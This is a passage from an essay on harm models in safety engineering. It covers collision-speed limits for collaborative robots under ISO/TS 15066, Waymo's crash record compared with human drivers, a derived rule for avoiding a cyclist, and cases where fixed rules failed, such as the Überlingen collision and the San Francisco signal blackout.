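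A robot can control its speed more easily than the force of a future collision, so engineers convert one into the other. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set out the derivation behind ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification that introduced the method in 2016. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which represents soft tissue. At the moment of greatest compression, the energy that went into the spring must not exceed what it holds at the maximum permitted force:

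$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}\,v^2 \le \frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_R} + \frac{1}{m_H}}$$

Here $m_R$ and $m_H$ are the effective masses of the robot and the body part, $v$ is their relative speed, and $k$ is the stiffness of the tissue. The same mass term made hitting a cyclist look mild in the energy formula of Tolksdorf and colleagues, but it doesn't cause that problem here because each body part has its own force limit.

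Take a small robot arm, a Franka Emika Panda with nothing in its grip, for which Zanella and colleagues calculate an effective mass of 5.545 kg. ISO/TS 15066 gives a forearm 2 kg. DGUV gives its stiffness as 40 N/mm, which is 40,000 N/m, and the limit for a brief impact is 320 N. The robot may then move at up to

$$v_{\max} = \frac{320}{\sqrt{40{,}000}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{5.545} + \frac{1}{2}} \approx 1.3 \text{ m/s},$$

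about walking pace. This assumes a blunt contact. If a tool touches the forearm muscle with an edge of only 0.2 cm², the pressure limit of 360 N/cm² allows just 72 N, and the maximum speed drops to 0.3 m/s.

The formula is less reliable when the arm can't move away, such as when the robot has pinned it against a table. With the sustained limit of 160 N, the ISO formula gives a speed limit of 0.66 m/s because it treats the forearm as a free 2 kg mass. Zanella and colleagues argue that the mass of a pinned arm should count as infinite, which lowers the speed limit to 0.34 m/s. At 0.66 m/s, the model predicts a peak force of about 311 N on the pinned arm. DGUV accepts brief peaks up to the higher limit of 320 N even when the arm is clamped, so the robot would narrowly pass if it reduced the force quickly enough. But with half a kilogram in its gripper, the robot could follow the ISO formula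 and still exceed that limit.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the main safety standard for robot installations, puts the contact limits in Annex M and, according to Zanella and colleagues, leaves them unchanged. The new edition also no longer treats the robot itself as collaborative. Engineers can design and check only a particular application as collaborative, because the same arm may be harmless with a foam gripper and dangerous with a blade.

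These robots work the way the proposed settlement would. Researchers studied pain and injury, committees turned the results into limits, and the robot monitors its own speed and force. But a robot that can't tell which part of the body it might hit has to assume it will be the face. Zanella and colleagues put the speed limit for the face at about 0.15 m/s for a brief impact, roughly a ninth of the forearm limit. A camera that can reliably distinguish an arm from a face would let the robot work much faster within the same limits. Keeping the harm model in the design process can therefore greatly reduce performance unless the robot can detect which limit applies.

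### Waymo's tests and its record

In testing, a harm model can change which version of the software looks safer. Suppose two versions go through the same 1,000 simulated conflicts with pedestrians. Version X hits ten people at 15 mph and version Y hits six at 30 mph. Y looks safer if we count only collisions, but according to Monfort and Mueller's injury curve, it would seriously injure three people on average, compared with one for X.

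Waymo compares its software's collision avoidance with a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the conflict, much like the attentive driver in its account of the Santa Monica crash. It measures the severity of real crashes by using sensor data to estimate how much each vehicle's speed changed, which it calls one of the most important predictors of injury when vehicles collide. In 41% of the reported vehicle-only crashes, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph, which usually means only dents and scratches.

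By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares their crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows below are derived from its published reductions.

| Outcome | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
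| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Motorcycle crash with injury | 8 | 43 | 82% |

This is a very good record, and people outside the cars benefit too. The rows for pedestrians and cyclists look no worse than the others, which suggests that Waymo did not protect its passengers by shifting risk to people outside the cars.

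The exact size of the reduction is less certain. With only three serious crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the human figure is exactly right. Waymo also relies on police reports to classify a crash as serious, and marks the outcome as unknown if it can't get the report in time. The human figures cover every driver in the area, including drunk and distracted ones, so the table doesn't show how Waymo compares with a careful driver. They also leave out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

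Injuries fell least in rear-end crashes, by 48%, compared with 96% in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Rear-end crashes account for 88 of the 183 crashes with injuries. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, so these may include many in which another vehicle hit a robotaxi from behind. It is still worth checking whether the robotaxis' own braking contributed, because a badly chosen braking threshold would show up in rear-end crashes.

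The main public measure of how safe Waymo's cars are doesn't count the number of people injured. Waymo classifies each crash by its worst injury, so a crash that seriously injures four people counts once. The company has good reasons for this, including that federal crash reports give only the highest severity.

Waymo doesn't appear to have published whether its planner prefers a slow impact to a fast one, or hitting a parked car to hitting a cyclist, when it can't avoid both. The software could have learned such preferences from the penalties Waymo uses in training, without any harm formula on the car. So the fleet's record is strong evidence that the whole process works, but it can't show whether the harm model should be on board.

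### A rule for the cyclist

The running example shows what a rule derived from a harm model might look like. Steering into the empty van was better than braking once the harm to the cyclist, $H$, exceeded 0.023, which on the American pedestrian curve corresponds to an impact speed of about 7 km/h. Designers could instruct the car to steer into a parked vehicle if one is within reach with nobody in or near it, and the car would otherwise hit a pedestrian or cyclist at more than 7 km/h. A second instruction could forbid steering into anyone who isn't already in danger.

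Under these combined rules, the car chooses the van and rules out the oncoming lane without calculating anyone's injuries while driving. The exact threshold is not very reliable, because the curve is unreliable at such low speeds and the occupant's harm of 0.02 is invented. But a cautious designer could raise the threshold to 15 km/h and still get the same answer for a cyclist hit at 21 km/h. A regulator or a court could read the rule and object to it before anyone got hurt.

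The threshold can be wrong when the situation differs from the one the designers had in mind. It assumes a 90% chance of hitting the cyclist. If the cyclist is already moving clear and the chance is only 20%, hitting the van is better only when $H$ is above 0.125, which corresponds to an impact at about 26 km/h. At 21 km/h the car should then brake, but under the rule it hits the van. The designers could fix this by making the threshold depend on the probability of a collision. They might then add the type of road user, the speed at which the car would hit the van, and so on.

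With enough such additions, the rule becomes a harm model with its answers stored in advance, much as ACAS X stores its instructions in a table. This is feasible for two aircraft, but a table for a street would be much larger. If four numbers describe each road user and each number can take ten values, one road user has 10,000 possible states and three have a trillion combinations. Nobody can check a table that large, so the designers have to choose between using a few coarse rules and having the car calculate harm as it drives.

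The two options overlap, because even an onboard harm model is mostly built during design. The Munich researchers fitted their injury curve, chose the weights and decided to leave out age before the planner ran. The car added only the positions, speeds and types of the road users around it. Designers always make the moral judgements in advance, and the open question is how much information about the actual situation the car may use in applying them.

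### When the rules stop fitting

In December 2025, a fire at a power substation darkened traffic signals across a third of San Francisco. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) describes how Waymo's cars followed their rule for dead signals, treating each junction as a four-way stop and sometimes asking a remote worker to confirm before going on. The requests came faster than staff could answer them, and cars stopped in the road, with several stuck at the same junctions. There were no crashes or injuries, and the fleet got through more than 7,000 dark junctions. The rule was sensible for one broken signal but worked badly when hundreds failed at once. An onboard estimate of collision injuries wouldn't have helped much, because the stopped cars were blocking traffic and weren't about to hit anyone.

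A deadlier failure occurred in aviation over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, when TCAS told the crew of one aircraft to climb and the crew of another to descend. The pilot who should have climbed followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead, and the two aircraft collided. TCAS was designed on the assumption that pilots would obey it, and its rules did not allow the reversal of instructions that would have saved both aircraft. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, engineers later changed the software to handle that situation, but making it robust in general required a new design. ACAS X allows for a range of pilot responses, but its designers hadn't modelled approaches to parallel runways, and in those encounters it issued over a third more alerts than TCAS.

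A rule can also go out of date even if nobody changes it. Drone operators estimate population density from maps, and EASA bases its map on the 2021 census, which records where people live, so an office district that is full at noon may look almost empty. Egis' *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem* describes a different fault, in which a more detailed map can make the same flight look more dangerous. Suppose 400 people live in one square kilometre, all of them in a single block 100 m across. On a map with 1 km squares, the density is 400 people per km² and a 1 m drone is in class 4. On a map with 100 m squares, the block has 40,000 people per km². Since the operator must use the highest density in the area, the flight moves up to class 6, even though the same people are in the same place. The finer map is more accurate, but the rule no longer measures what it was meant to measure.

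Robot safety engineers plan for this kind of drift. DGUV recommends inspecting collaborative robots once a year. It also wants engineers to recheck forces and pressures after a new program, a changed part, a repair or an accident, and notes that worn joints and brakes can alter them. Its guide applies only to industrial robots, so a household robot that met the same limits might not be safe around a toddler.

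Whoever sets the rules for cars likewise has to record which injuries each rule is supposed to prevent, and under what assumptions. Without that record, the next engineer can't tell when a rule needs to change. A speed limit that a company derives for a low car would be too high for a pickup, which is much more likely to cause a serious injury at 35 mph. A braking threshold tuned in Phoenix may be wrong on snow, and a following distance chosen for human drivers may be wrong on a street full of robotaxis that react faster. An onboard model would adjust to some of these changes, such as longer braking distances, but in a new vehicle it would still rely on the old vehicle's injury curve, as the fixed rules would.
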